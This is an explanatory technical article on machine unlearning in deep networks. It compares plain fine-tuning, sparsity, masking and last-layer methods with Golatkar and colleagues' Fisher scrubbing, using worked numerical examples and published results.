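# Fine-tuning and scrubbing as ways to remove the influence of training data from deep networks

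## What it means for a network to forget training data

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training examples from a trained model. Much of the research concerns deep neural networks, for which nobody has an exact method that takes little compute.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To classify a picture, the formula turns a list of its pixel values into one score per possible label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The training program moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction and repeats with the next batch of examples, often many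 thousands of times.

Suppose someone wants to remove the influence of certain training examples from a network that has already been trained. Those examples are the forget set, and the rest of the training data, whose influence may remain, is the retain set. The original model is the network trained on both sets, before any attempt at removal.

One motive for making a network forget training data is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that organisations erase their personal data, and the legal commentary *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* says authorities can also order the deletion of unlawfully processed data. Whether Article 17 applies to trained models is still disputed, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out. The other motive is to repair networks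 trained on faulty data. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) lists outdated examples, wrong labels, deliberately poisoned samples and data that carry harmful biases.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting a stored picture prevents its future use but does not change the weights of a network already trained on it. No one can identify which part of the weights came from that picture, because each training step starts from the weights produced by earlier steps. An example that changed the weights early in training therefore also affected every later step, including those taken on other examples.

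Some simpler models allow clean deletion. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers from fixed, hand-designed filters followed by a linear layer whose weights are computed with an exact formula. The training data enter that formula only through sums, so deleting an example mostly means subtracting its share and solving again. Over 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining every time, up to rounding error. But the classifiers were only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Deep networks do much better, but gradient training doesn't produce a sum from which an example's share can be subtracted.

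The sure way to make a deep network forget training data is to discard its weights and train from scratch on the retain set alone. The resulting retrained model is the reference for success because nothing in its weights can have come from the forget set. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, often too much to be practical for today's largest models. Bogen and colleagues add that thousands of people might ask for deletion; a company could batch the requests but would still have to retrain repeatedly. Researchers therefore look for methods that start from the original model and produce something like the retrained one with a fraction of the computation.

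Retraining without the forget set gives a different network each time, because the starting weights and the order of examples are random. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore trained ten reference networks this way. When they compared another retrained network with those ten on the pictures in the forget set, the internal activations had an average similarity of 0.80, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. By this measure, a forgetting method that reached 0.80 would do as well as retraining.

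Kurmanji and colleagues report two objections to using retraining as the yardstick. Thudi and colleagues showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so arriving at a particular set of weights does not prove forgetting. Goel and colleagues argued that retraining under different settings gives different models, so failing to match a particular one does not prove that forgetting failed. Both objections are strongest against a comparison with a single network. They are weaker when one compares the distributions of networks that each procedure can produce, as the formal definitions do. A certificate also concerns these distributions. It is a proof that a forgetting method's output is statistically close to that of a procedure that never used the forget set.

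### Three goals that often go under one name

One goal of forgetting is for the network to match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten (the forget set), with the same predictions, confidence and kinds of mistake. Another is for the weights to hold no recoverable information about the forget set, whatever the outputs look like. A third is for the network to be as wrong as possible on the forget set.

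A network can easily meet one of these goals without meeting the other. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, note that replacing the weights with a constant would satisfy their definition of forgetting. Such a network contains no information about the forget set or anything else, so it is useless and looks nothing like a retrained model. Conversely, matching a retrained model's predictions is only weak evidence about what the weights contain.

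Making the network as wrong as possible on the forget set is a reasonable aim when the labels in that set are the problem. Kurmanji and colleagues recommend it for removing biases, where the model should never repeat the unwanted label. For privacy, they want the forget error (the share of forget-set examples that the model labels wrongly) to be only as high as the retrained model's. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should be kept for matching a retrained model, because making a model fail on chosen questions is a different task that needs different tests.

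A forget error of 100% is usually the wrong target, because a network can correctly label many pictures it was never trained on. Golatkar and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and chose 100 pictures from one class to forget, keeping the rest of that class. The original network labelled all 100 correctly. A network retrained without them still labelled about 81 correctly (an error of 19.3%), because it had generalised from the remaining pictures of the class. The error can be even lower when the forget set is drawn at random. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a network retrained without a random 1% of CIFAR-10 mislabelled only 5.85% of the removed pictures, close to its 6.83% error on the test pictures, which were also outside its training data.

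A model that mislabelled all 100 would therefore behave unlike any retrained model, and an observer could use this difference to work out which pictures someone had asked to remove. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after the way an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it.

The correct forget error depends on which examples are being forgotten. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained with an example gives that example's label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores near 1, because only a network trained on that picture would answer "chair". An ordinary cat scores near 0. If the forget set contains only ordinary examples, leaving the original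 model unchanged is already close to correct. For atypical examples, the original and retrained models can differ widely. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that a model retrained without unusual pictures of aeroplanes labelled only about half of them correctly.

### What the retain set gives away

For the same reason, Golatkar and colleagues count as a trace only the information that the weights reveal about the forget set beyond what the retain set already implies. In their example, the training data are photographs of faces, and one can guess that the people in the forget set have two eyes without looking at the network.

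Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse drawings, but it can still produce a recognisable Mickey because people photographed the character and licensed the photographs. This is unsatisfactory for someone who wants no Mickey in the outputs, but it is not a failure to forget training data, because the model never trained on those drawings.

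When forgetting is judged by comparison with a retrained model, it can also require more than failure on the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues imagine a language model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. Making the model fail on those problems would be easy, but if the solutions gave it a general skill that it would not have learned from the retain set, that skill is part of their influence and should also be removed. The skill may stay if a retrained model would have it anyway.

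### Forgetting a class and forgetting examples

Researchers choose forget sets in two main ways, which *Erase at the Core* (2026) calls class-wise and sample-wise. Class forgetting removes every example of one category, such as all the birds. Example forgetting removes some examples but keeps others of the same category. The choice changes what counts as success, as the CIFAR-10 results of Golatkar and colleagues show. The bottom row of the table shows a trick they call hiding, which deletes only the part of the final layer that produces the class's score.

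| Network | Forget error, 100 pictures removed | Test error, 100 pictures removed | Forget error, whole class removed | Test error, whole class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained model | 19.3% | 14.6% | 100% | 21.1% |
| Hiding | 100% | 21.0% | 100% | 21.0% |

Hiding is plainly wrong on both counts when a hundred pictures are removed, but almost indistinguishable from retraining when a whole class is removed. A network that has never had a training example labeled "bird" will not answer "bird", so the correct forget error is 100%, whether the goal is to match a retrained model or to be as wrong as possible. Class forgetting is therefore an easy test, because a method can do well on it by blocking one label.

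In an intermediate case, the forget set contains a few examples of a category, but the aim is to forget the whole category. Triantafillou and colleagues propose reserving "unlearning" for this case and calling the removal of only the given examples "untraining". The reference model for unlearning is therefore a network trained without any example of the category, including those outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues class the work of Golatkar, Achille and Soatto as untraining.

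### Erasure and suppression

When the forget set is a whole class, such as birds, hiding gives the right outputs but leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so those layers still compute whatever they did about birds. This is suppression, in which the outputs no longer show the forget set's influence but someone could still recover it from the weights. Erasure means that the weights contain no trace of the forget set that would distinguish the model from one retrained without it.

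No score computed from outputs alone can distinguish a network that has forgotten training data from one that still holds the information internally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. They start with any network that passes the output tests, add all the internal features of the original model, and connect those features to the output with weights of zero. The new network gives the same outputs as the one they started with, but it still contains all the information in the original model's features.

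To tell whether a network has erased training data or only suppressed it, researchers need to intervene on the network or examine its internals, and compare it with a model retrained without that data. Siddiqui and colleagues did this in their experiment with unusual aeroplane pictures. After various forgetting methods, accuracy on the forget set had fallen to around 50%, the same as the retrained model's. They then trained the networks further on the retain set only, and accuracy on the forget set climbed back to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at 50% after the same further training. Since the retain set could not supply the missing labels to the retrained model, the recovery in the other networks must have come from something left in their weights. The team saw no such contrast on typical examples, as expected, because there was little to erase.

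Recovering a forgotten class from a network is evidence that a removal method failed only if the class is more recoverable than it is, under the same test, in a model retrained without it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter notion of deletion, under which no layer may keep any representation specific to the forgotten class. The test copies selected internal features of the original model into the altered one and checks whether the forgotten class comes back. The bird class of CIFAR-10 came back at rates of 96% to almost 100%, depending on the layer, even in a network retrained without birds. That network had started from a model already trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger picture collection, rather than from random weights, and the paper attributes the result to features inherited from that model.

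A network has failed if it falls outside the range of retrained models, but falling inside that range shows only that it passed that particular test. Yong and colleagues state this limit for their own measurements. Even exact erasure does not conceal that a deletion took place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an attacker who had their exactly updated models from both before and after a deletion could identify the deleted records with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

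### "Scrubbing" and "SCRUB"

Scrubbing and SCRUB are different methods, so results for one are not evidence about the other. Scrubbing, a family of methods that Golatkar and colleagues began, changes the weights directly. It shifts them towards the values that training without the forget set would have given, adds random noise to destroy information the forget set left in them, or does both. SCRUB ("SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound"), which Kurmanji and colleagues published in 2023, trains a copy of the original model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. Its basic form aims for a high error on the forget set, and an optional step goes back to an earlier point in the process when privacy requires a lower error. Plain fine-tuning is simpler than both and only continues training the original model on the retain set.

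## Fine-tuning on the retained data, and why the plain version changes little

Plain fine-tuning trains a copy of the original model further on the retain set alone, usually with the same loss function as the original training. The practitioner has to choose the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and the number of passes through the data. The loss covers only the retain set, so nothing in the procedure measures forgetting or indicates when to stop.

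Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) give a typical recipe in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, for 182 passes, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and then declined. They then fine-tuned it for 10 passes at a rate of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 82 minutes for retraining from scratch.

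Fine-tuning on the retain set is attractive because it takes little compute and gives the network a chance to learn things that bad data had kept it from learning. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, imagine a training set with two classes in which half the examples of each class carry the other's label. A large network can fit all these labels, but it does little better than guessing on new examples. If the forget set is the mislabelled half, a model retrained on the other half should classify new examples well, and a method that only deletes information could not match it.

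### Catastrophic forgetting as the rationale

When a neural network learns one task and then trains only on another, it tends to get worse at the first. Its accuracy on that task can collapse, because the new training changes weights that the old task depended on and nothing restores them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the reason to expect fine-tuning to work, as do Goel and colleagues. If a network trains without the forget set, it should gradually lose what it learned from that set.

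Golatkar and colleagues object that a network can lose a skill while its weights still reveal something about the data it learned the skill from. Catastrophic forgetting could therefore suppress the skill without erasing that information.

The analogy also has a more basic weakness. In the usual demonstrations, the second task is new to the network, so its loss is high at first and the gradients are large. But the original model has already trained on the retain set, often until it labelled every example correctly, so there may be almost no gradient left to change the weights.

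### An example with two weights

A model with two weights shows what happens when the gradient disappears. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. The retain set is the single point (1, 0) with target 1, and the forget set is the single point (1, 1) with target 3. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the target.

Original training has to fit both points. The retained point fixes the first weight at 1, and the forgotten point then requires the second to be 2, so the original weights are (1, 2).

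Fine-tuning uses only the retained point. The gradient of the loss is twice the prediction error times the input, which is 2 × (1 − 1) × (1, 0), or (0, 0). The weights therefore stay at (1, 2), and the model still predicts 3 for the forgotten point. More passes or a higher learning rate would make no difference. If the first weight had been slightly off, fine-tuning would have corrected only that weight, because the second input of the retained point is 0, which makes the gradient for the second weight always 0.

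Retraining from (0, 0) on the same point raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0. The resulting model, (1, 0), predicts 1 for the forgotten point. Both (1, 2) and (1, 0) fit the retain set perfectly, so their loss on it is the same. Which one training reaches depends only on where it starts.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove the general version for linear models. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only reach weights that are combinations of the training inputs. Anyone who knows that training started from zero and sees the weights (1, 2) can therefore tell that the model learned from something besides the retained point, since (1, 2) is not a multiple of (1, 0). Block and colleagues also show that, when the original weights are the smallest that fit all the data, you can get the retrained weights by keeping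 the part that is a combination of the retained inputs and removing the rest, which plain fine-tuning leaves unchanged. In the example, removing the rest means setting the second weight to 0.

### The theorems of Ding and colleagues

Ding and colleagues study linear models with more weights than training examples, so that many different weight vectors fit the data perfectly. They treat the three models as solutions to three optimisation problems:

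- The original weights, w_o, are the shortest vector that fits the whole training set. (The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)
- The fine-tuned weights, w_t, are the vector closest to w_o that fits the fine-tuning data, which may be all or part of the retain set.
- The retrained weights, w_g, are the shortest vector that fits the retain set.

The solution to the fine-tuning problem is

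w_t = (I − P) w_o + P w\*

where w\* is the vector that generated all the targets. The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that is a combination of the fine-tuning inputs, and I − P keeps the remainder. The formula therefore leaves the original weights unchanged wherever the fine-tuning data have no bearing on them, and puts in the correct values everywhere else. But the original weights already fit those data, so they already have the correct values there, and w_t equals w_o.

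Theorem 1 covers the case where no feature is non-zero in both the retain set and the forget set. The fine-tuned model then has zero loss on both sets. The retrained model also has zero loss on the retain set, but it predicts 0 for every forgotten example, so its loss on the forget set is the average squared target.

Theorem 2 allows the retained and forgotten points to share features, as they do in the two-weight example, where the first input is 1 in both points. A retrained model can apply what it learned from the shared feature to the forgotten examples, so it predicts 1 instead of 0 for the forgotten point, with a squared error of 4. The fine-tuned model still has zero loss on both sets, however many features they share. Ding and colleagues also ran a simulation with 30 retained and 10 forgotten points, with either no shared features or eight. The fine-tuned model's loss on the forgotten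 points stayed at zero, however many retained points they used.

These theorems follow almost directly from the problem setup. Ding and colleagues model fine-tuning as the smallest change that makes the weights fit the retained data, so weights that already fit need no change. The theorems also show that the failure does not depend on how much the two sets resemble each other.

Fine-tuning on the retained data can also leave a nonlinear model unchanged. Block and colleagues consider any model that fits every training example exactly, with a loss that is lowest at an exact fit. The loss gradient is then zero on every example, so the weights don't change with a step down the gradient on the retain set or a step up the gradient on the forget set. If the method also adds noise, the noise is the only change. The same problem affects the mislabelled classes that Goel and colleagues imagine. If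 the network has already fitted the correctly labelled half, fine-tuning on that half gives it no gradient to learn from.

### What weight decay changes

Weight decay is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In ordinary gradient descent, it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, say 0.99, at each step. In the two-weight example, the retained point has no effect on the second weight, so decay shrinks that weight from 2 to about 0.2 after 230 steps. Decay shrinks the first weight too, but training on the retained point raises it whenever it drops below 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, it settles at about 0.95. The prediction for the forgotten point is then about 1.15, close to the retrained model's 1. The prediction for the retained point is 5% too low, which a few more steps without decay would correct.

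But a loss of 1% per step is much faster than usual. A common decay setting for image classifiers is 0.0005. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Ding and colleagues used, this would shrink an unopposed weight by 0.0005% per step. Ten passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images take about 4,000 steps, which would shrink the weight by about 2% in total. Ordinary weight decay can therefore do little in a short fine-tuning run. A stronger setting works faster but also pulls harder on the weights that the network uses for the retain set.

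### Where deep networks depart from the linear model

Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1. Finite scores cannot produce that probability, so small gradients remain after training. How much these gradients change the network depends on the fine-tuning settings. Ding and colleagues used a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, and their fine-tuned network was 99.9% accurate on the retain set and 94.3% accurate on test pictures, almost the same as a retrained one. Jia and colleagues used the same method, kind of network and forget set, but got 96.6% and 90.1%. Their fine-tuning had clearly moved the weights further, and their network's error on the forget set was also higher (6.8% against 0.2%). Different learning rates or schedules probably explain the gap, but some of the extra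 forget error must come from a general loss of accuracy rather than from forgetting.

In the linear model, each weight belongs to one input feature, so a retained example cannot affect a weight that only the forgotten examples use. In a deep network, nearly all the weights help process every picture, so small steps on retained pictures also change the outputs for forgotten ones. However, nothing directs those changes towards the outputs of a retrained model.

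When the forget set is a whole class, fine-tuning on the retained data pushes the network toward forgetting that class, which does not happen in the linear model. For each training picture, the cross-entropy gradient raises the score of the correct label and lowers the scores of all the others. No retained picture has the missing label, so every picture pushes that label's score down. If only some pictures of a class are in the forget set, the ones that remain keep pushing the score up. The downward push on a missing label may explain why, even when Goel and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a network, the share of the forgotten class's training pictures that still received its label fell from 98% to 18%. The push is weak, though, when the network already gives the missing label almost no probability on the retained pictures.

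Block and colleagues compared fine-tuning with and without a penalty on squared weights in small nonlinear networks. In one experiment, the retained points lay on a sine curve, while the forgotten points all had the value 1.5 and pulled the network away from the curve. They measured the largest gap between the network's output and the curve. After 100 passes, the median gap was 1.85 for plain fine-tuning and 1.67 with the penalty. After 1,000 passes, it was 1.58 and 1.29, respectively. Unlike in the linear model, plain fine-tuning improved with time, and the penalty helped a little. But the results varied so much between the 20 trials that these differences are only suggestive.

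Block and colleagues also tested whether a network would change how it solves a problem. The networks had to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in coloured pictures. In the full training set, colour did not reliably match the digit, so the original networks relied on shape. In the retain set colour always matched the digit, so a retrained network would use colour alone, which is easier to learn. They therefore measured how often the networks answered according to colour, where guessing would give 50%. With a tenth of the retain set and ten passes, plain fine-tuning reached 73% and the version with the penalty reached 92%. With only a hundredth of the retain set, the penalty made no difference (76% and 75%). The networks could already classify the retained pictures perfectly by shape, so minimising the loss did little to stop them using it.

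Block and colleagues' own method, MinNorm-OG, reached 100% in both cases. It shrinks the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the predictions for a sample of retained examples unchanged, and then takes an ordinary training step on the retain set. This closely follows the linear theory. They have proofs for linear networks and two-layer networks, but not for deep nonlinear ones.

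### Sparsity

Jia and colleagues add a different penalty to fine-tuning, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the L1 norm). This penalty subtracts a fixed amount, rather than a fixed percentage, from the size of each weight at every step, so a weight that doesn't affect the loss on the retained data can fall to zero. If the amount is 0.01, the second weight in the two-weight example goes from 2 to 0 in 200 steps. The resulting network is sparse, meaning that many of its weights are zero or close to it.

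The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. Jia and colleagues searched values from 0.00001 to 0.1, weighing test accuracy against forget error, and settled on about 0.0005. When they kept the penalty constant while forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 87.3%, seven points below the retrained network's. Starting with a stronger penalty and steadily reducing it raised accuracy to 91.3%. That order makes sense, since the early steps remove weights and the later ones repair the damage on the retain set. The procedure took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining.

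Jia and colleagues also tried making the network sparse before fine-tuning. The simplest way is to set the smallest weights of the original model to zero, for instance the smallest 95%, and fine-tune the rest. This brought the fine-tuned network closer to a retrained one. A more elaborate technique, which alternates between removing weights and retraining, gave the best test accuracy but did not help with forgetting. They attribute this to the technique's heavy reliance on the training data, including the forget set, to determine which weights to keep.

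The theoretical argument for sparsity concerns gradient ascent, a method that raises the loss on the forget set, and does not directly cover fine-tuning. It bounds the distance between the weights gradient ascent produces and those of a retrained model, and this bound shrinks as more weights are zero. The case for sparse fine-tuning therefore depends on the experiments.

Sparsity also does not make up for leaving out the forget set when the goal is to make the model reject the forgotten labels. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) tested five methods on networks of many widths, tuning each method separately for each width. Only the L1 version used the retain set alone. In networks wide enough to fit at least 99.9% of their training examples, it failed to raise the forget error the way the other methods did. This would be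 expected if the wide networks had memorised the unwanted labels, because nothing in the L1 objective specifically opposes them.

### Masking

If the problem is that fine-tuning leaves some weights unchanged, one could set those weights to zero first. Ding and colleagues show in their Theorem 3 that when the retained and forgotten examples share no features, zeroing every weight that belongs only to the forgotten examples and then fine-tuning gives the same losses as retraining. The two-weight example works out the same way, even though its points share a feature. Setting the second weight to 0 gives (1, 0), and fine-tuning doesn't change it.

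Ding and colleagues find that keeping the weights for features shared by the retain and forget sets preserves the zero loss on the retain set and makes little difference to forgetting. Zeroing these weights can harm performance on the retain set, but only if the later fine-tuning uses too few retained examples to restore them. In the two-weight example, zeroing both weights does no lasting harm, because training on the retained point brings the first weight back to 1.

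No one can tell by inspection which weights in a deep network belong to which examples, so researchers use gradients to choose which weights to change. The existing method SalUn changes only the weights for which the loss on the forget set has the largest gradients. By contrast, retention-based masking, proposed by Ding and colleagues, finds the weights with the largest gradients on the retain set, holds them fixed and changes the others.

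Both methods then train the selected weights so that the network gives random wrong labels to the forget set and correct labels to the retain set, whereas Theorem 3 describes setting those weights to zero. In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, both came much closer than plain fine-tuning to the retrained model's error on the forget set. But plain fine-tuning also lacks the wrong-label training, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the mask.

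### Changing only the last layers

Goel and colleagues proposed two simple methods that freeze a network's early layers. CF-k, short for "catastrophically forgetting the last k layers", fine-tunes the k layers nearest the output on the retain set, starting from their original weights. EU-k, short for "exact-unlearning the last k layers", resets those layers to random weights before training them on the retain set. If k covers the whole network, CF-k becomes plain fine-tuning and EU-k becomes full retraining.

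They chose the last layers because early layers tend to detect general features, such as edges, while later ones depend more on the particular dataset, so information about the forget set seems more likely to be in the later layers. Training only the last layers also saves computation, because early layers take the most computation to train. Later researchers have picked different cut-off points. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), for example, updates the final layer and the last two residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut connection around them.

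EU-k solves the vanishing gradient problem, because random weights do not fit the retain set and have to learn it again. But it is exact only for the layers it replaces. The frozen layers were trained on the forget set, and the new layers learn from the features they produce. In a 110-layer network, Goel and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer left a lot of information about mislabelled examples in the other layers. Retraining the last 10 layers removed more of it, and retraining the last 50 removed more still. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that retraining the last few layers did not effectively remove 100 individual pictures per class from a CIFAR-10 network, although it could work well for whole classes.

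CF-k starts training the last layers from their original weights, so in principle it has the same weakness as plain fine-tuning. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the two were about equally poor at forgetting. In tests by Goel and colleagues, however, CF-k removed almost as much as EU-k for the same number of layers, in about half the time, because layers that start from trained weights need far fewer passes. On a small five-class dataset, CF-k took 5.2 seconds for the last ten layers. EU-k took 10.8 seconds, only slightly less than the 12.3 seconds needed to retrain the whole network.

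How the original model was trained also affects how well these methods work. Goel and colleagues trained some networks with early stopping, which ends training before the network has fully memorised its data, and with CutMix, which pastes parts of one picture into another. Because these networks had memorised less of the forget set, retraining their last 10 layers removed nearly as much of its influence as retraining the last 50 layers of an ordinary network.

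## Scrubbing: shifting the weights and adding noise

To remove the forget set's influence, scrubbing changes the weights in a single step rather than through further training. It calculates the change from the slope and curvature of the loss, then adds random noise to mask errors in the calculation. Golatkar and colleagues judge the result by a definition of forgetting that covers everything an attacker could learn from the weights.

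### The readout definition

A readout function is anything someone can compute from a network's weights, such as the network's confidence on a particular image, its error on the forget set, or the number of passes needed to relearn that set. Training is random, so a readout has a probability distribution. Scrubbing succeeds for a given readout function if the readout has the same distribution after scrubbing as it does after a reference procedure that never uses the forget set. The reference procedure trains on the retain set and may then alter the weights, for example by adding noise.

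The reference must not depend on the forget set, or the definition could be met without removing anything. For example, someone could leave the original model unchanged and choose as the reference a procedure that discards the weights and retrains on all the data. The distributions would then match.

The reference procedure may add noise to the retrained network, so a scrubbed network only has to resemble a noisy retrained network. A network retrained without added noise may be more accurate than either.

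The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, where p and q are an outcome's probabilities under the first and second distributions. If scrubbed networks answer "bird" to some picture 80% of the time and reference networks do so 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical.

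Golatkar and colleagues prove that applying a readout function to the weights cannot increase the divergence between the weight distributions, because processing the weights cannot add information. If that divergence is small, it is also small for the outputs of every readout function, including ones nobody has thought of. The divergence between the weight distributions also limits how much a readout can reveal, on average, about any attribute of the forget set.

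The definition is related to differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one training example barely changes the distribution of trained weights. Deep networks are hard to train this way without losing accuracy. Scrubbing protects only the examples that someone has asked to remove, and only after training, so the original model can be trained normally.

### The Forgetting Lagrangian

Adding enough noise to the weights makes any two networks indistinguishable, but it also makes them useless. Golatkar and colleagues express the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise, the Forgetting Lagrangian:

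expected loss on the retain set + λ × KL divergence from the reference

The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for each nat of information removed.

Nobody can calculate this divergence directly for a deep network, because the distribution of weights over all possible training runs is too complicated. But it can't exceed the average divergence between pairs of runs that use the same random seed, one with the forget set and one without. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and has the same variance in both runs, the divergence for a pair is simple. For one weight, it is

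½ × (miss)² / (noise variance)

where the miss is the distance between the shifted weight and the retrained weight before any noise. A miss of 0.1 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 0.5 nats. If the standard deviation is 1, it leaves 0.005 nats.

When the noise on each weight is independent, these amounts add up. If each of a million weights differs from its retrained value by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 5,000 nats remain in total. The formula also gives two ways to reduce this total: move the weights closer to the retrained ones, or add more noise in the directions where they differ.

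### The Newton step

If the loss is quadratic, one step can reach the retrained weights exactly. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with a loss of 2(w − 1)² on the retained data and 2(w − 2)² on the forget set. Training on all the data minimizes the sum of the two losses, which gives an original weight of 1.5. Retraining on the retained data alone would give a weight of 1.

The gradient of the retained loss is 4(w − 1), which equals 2 at the original weight. The curvature, or the rate at which the gradient changes as w changes, is 4 everywhere. To bring the gradient from 2 down to 0, the weight must therefore move back by 2/4, or 0.5, and it lands on 1. This is a Newton step. With many weights, the rule is

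new w = w − B⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the retained loss and B is its Hessian, the matrix of all its second derivatives.

The step can be computed without the retain set if the Hessian of the total loss was saved after training. At the original weight the total gradient is zero, so the retained gradient is minus the forget set's gradient, which is −2 here. Subtracting the forget set's Hessian from the saved Hessian gives B (here 8 − 4 = 4). Golatkar and colleagues recommend saving this Hessian in case the retained data later become unavailable.

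If training stopped before it reached the minimum, the final weights depend on where it started. For quadratic losses, one can calculate the training path backwards from the final weights to the starting point, then forwards for the same length of time using only the retained loss. The full formula combines these two calculations and becomes the Newton step when training has converged.

Golatkar and colleagues tried the full formula, with noise, on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is not quadratic. One class consisted of two clusters of points, and the forget set was one of those clusters. They trained the model 100 times with different seeds to estimate the distributions of weights with and without that cluster. After scrubbing, the distributions overlapped almost perfectly, with less than 1 nat of information left.

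### How much noise to add, and where

In a deep network, the Newton step would not give exactly the weights that training without the removed data would have produced, because the loss is not quadratic, training moves in separate steps on random batches, and the Hessian is too large to compute. The added noise has to hide the remaining difference.

Suppose that, in the one-weight example, the step typically misses by 0.1. Noise with variance v adds 2v to the expected retained loss and leaves 0.005/v nats. With λ = 1, the best variance is 0.05, which adds 0.1 to the loss and leaves 0.1 nats. With λ = 0.01, the best variance is 0.005, which raises the loss by 0.01 but leaves 1 nat.

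If the shift misses its target by about the same amount in every direction, the best noise variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. A weight with a hundredth of another's curvature gets ten times the variance, because changing it does less harm to performance on the retain set.

Golatkar and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, one draws labels from the network's own predicted probabilities, takes the gradient of each label's log-probability, and averages the pairwise products of the gradient's entries. The Fisher matrix never has negative curvature, which a deep network's Hessian can have. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that the two matrices are equal in some cases, such as linear logistic regression.

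The full Fisher matrix is still too big, since a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. The deep-network version keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. Each number measures how strongly the network's predictions on the retain set respond to that weight alone.

### The deep-network version only adds noise

The diagonal turned out to be too crude for a Newton step, although it was good enough for choosing the noise. Golatkar and colleagues therefore dropped the shift. Fisher scrubbing of a deep network leaves the original weights where they are and adds noise:

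new w = w + (λσ²)^¼ F^(−¼) n

Here F is the diagonal Fisher matrix on the retain set, σ is the typical size of the miss, and n is standard Gaussian noise. In practice, F^(−½) worked better than F^(−¼). The F^(−½) version makes the contrast between important and unimportant weights sharper.

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* describes scrubbing as a Newton correction with noise, which fits the theory and the logistic regression version. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes the noise as hiding the difference between two models that the method assumes are already close, which better matches what happens in deep networks.

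In the earlier two-weight example, the original weights were (1, 2) and the retrained weights were (1, 0). The retained point did not involve the second weight, so the loss on the retain set has no curvature along that weight, and adding any amount of noise to it leaves the loss unchanged. Noise alone, if there is enough of it, can therefore hide the 2 completely. But it also makes the prediction for the forgotten point random, whereas an ordinary retrained model predicts 1.

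In a similar example, Golatkar and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits from the same random seed, one with the digit 5 and one without. Some filters (small pattern detectors inside the network) had specialised in 5s and differed between the networks, while others were identical. Adding noise mainly to the specialised filters destroys what they encode about 5s and leaves most other information intact.

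This only works if the original and retrained weights are close. Otherwise the noise must be large enough to cover the distance between them, and it hurts performance on the retain set too. Golatkar and colleagues kept the distance short by assuming a small forget set and starting both networks from the same weights, pretrained on a different dataset. Pretraining leaves less time for the runs to drift apart, but the method then doesn't protect the pretraining data.

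As evidence for the assumption, they measured the loss on the retained data along the straight line from the original weights to the retrained ones. The loss barely changed, so adding noise along that line would do little harm. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the line may still be long and the method does not identify its direction. Kurmanji and colleagues got poor results from scrubbing, and suspect that one reason is that the assumption often fails.

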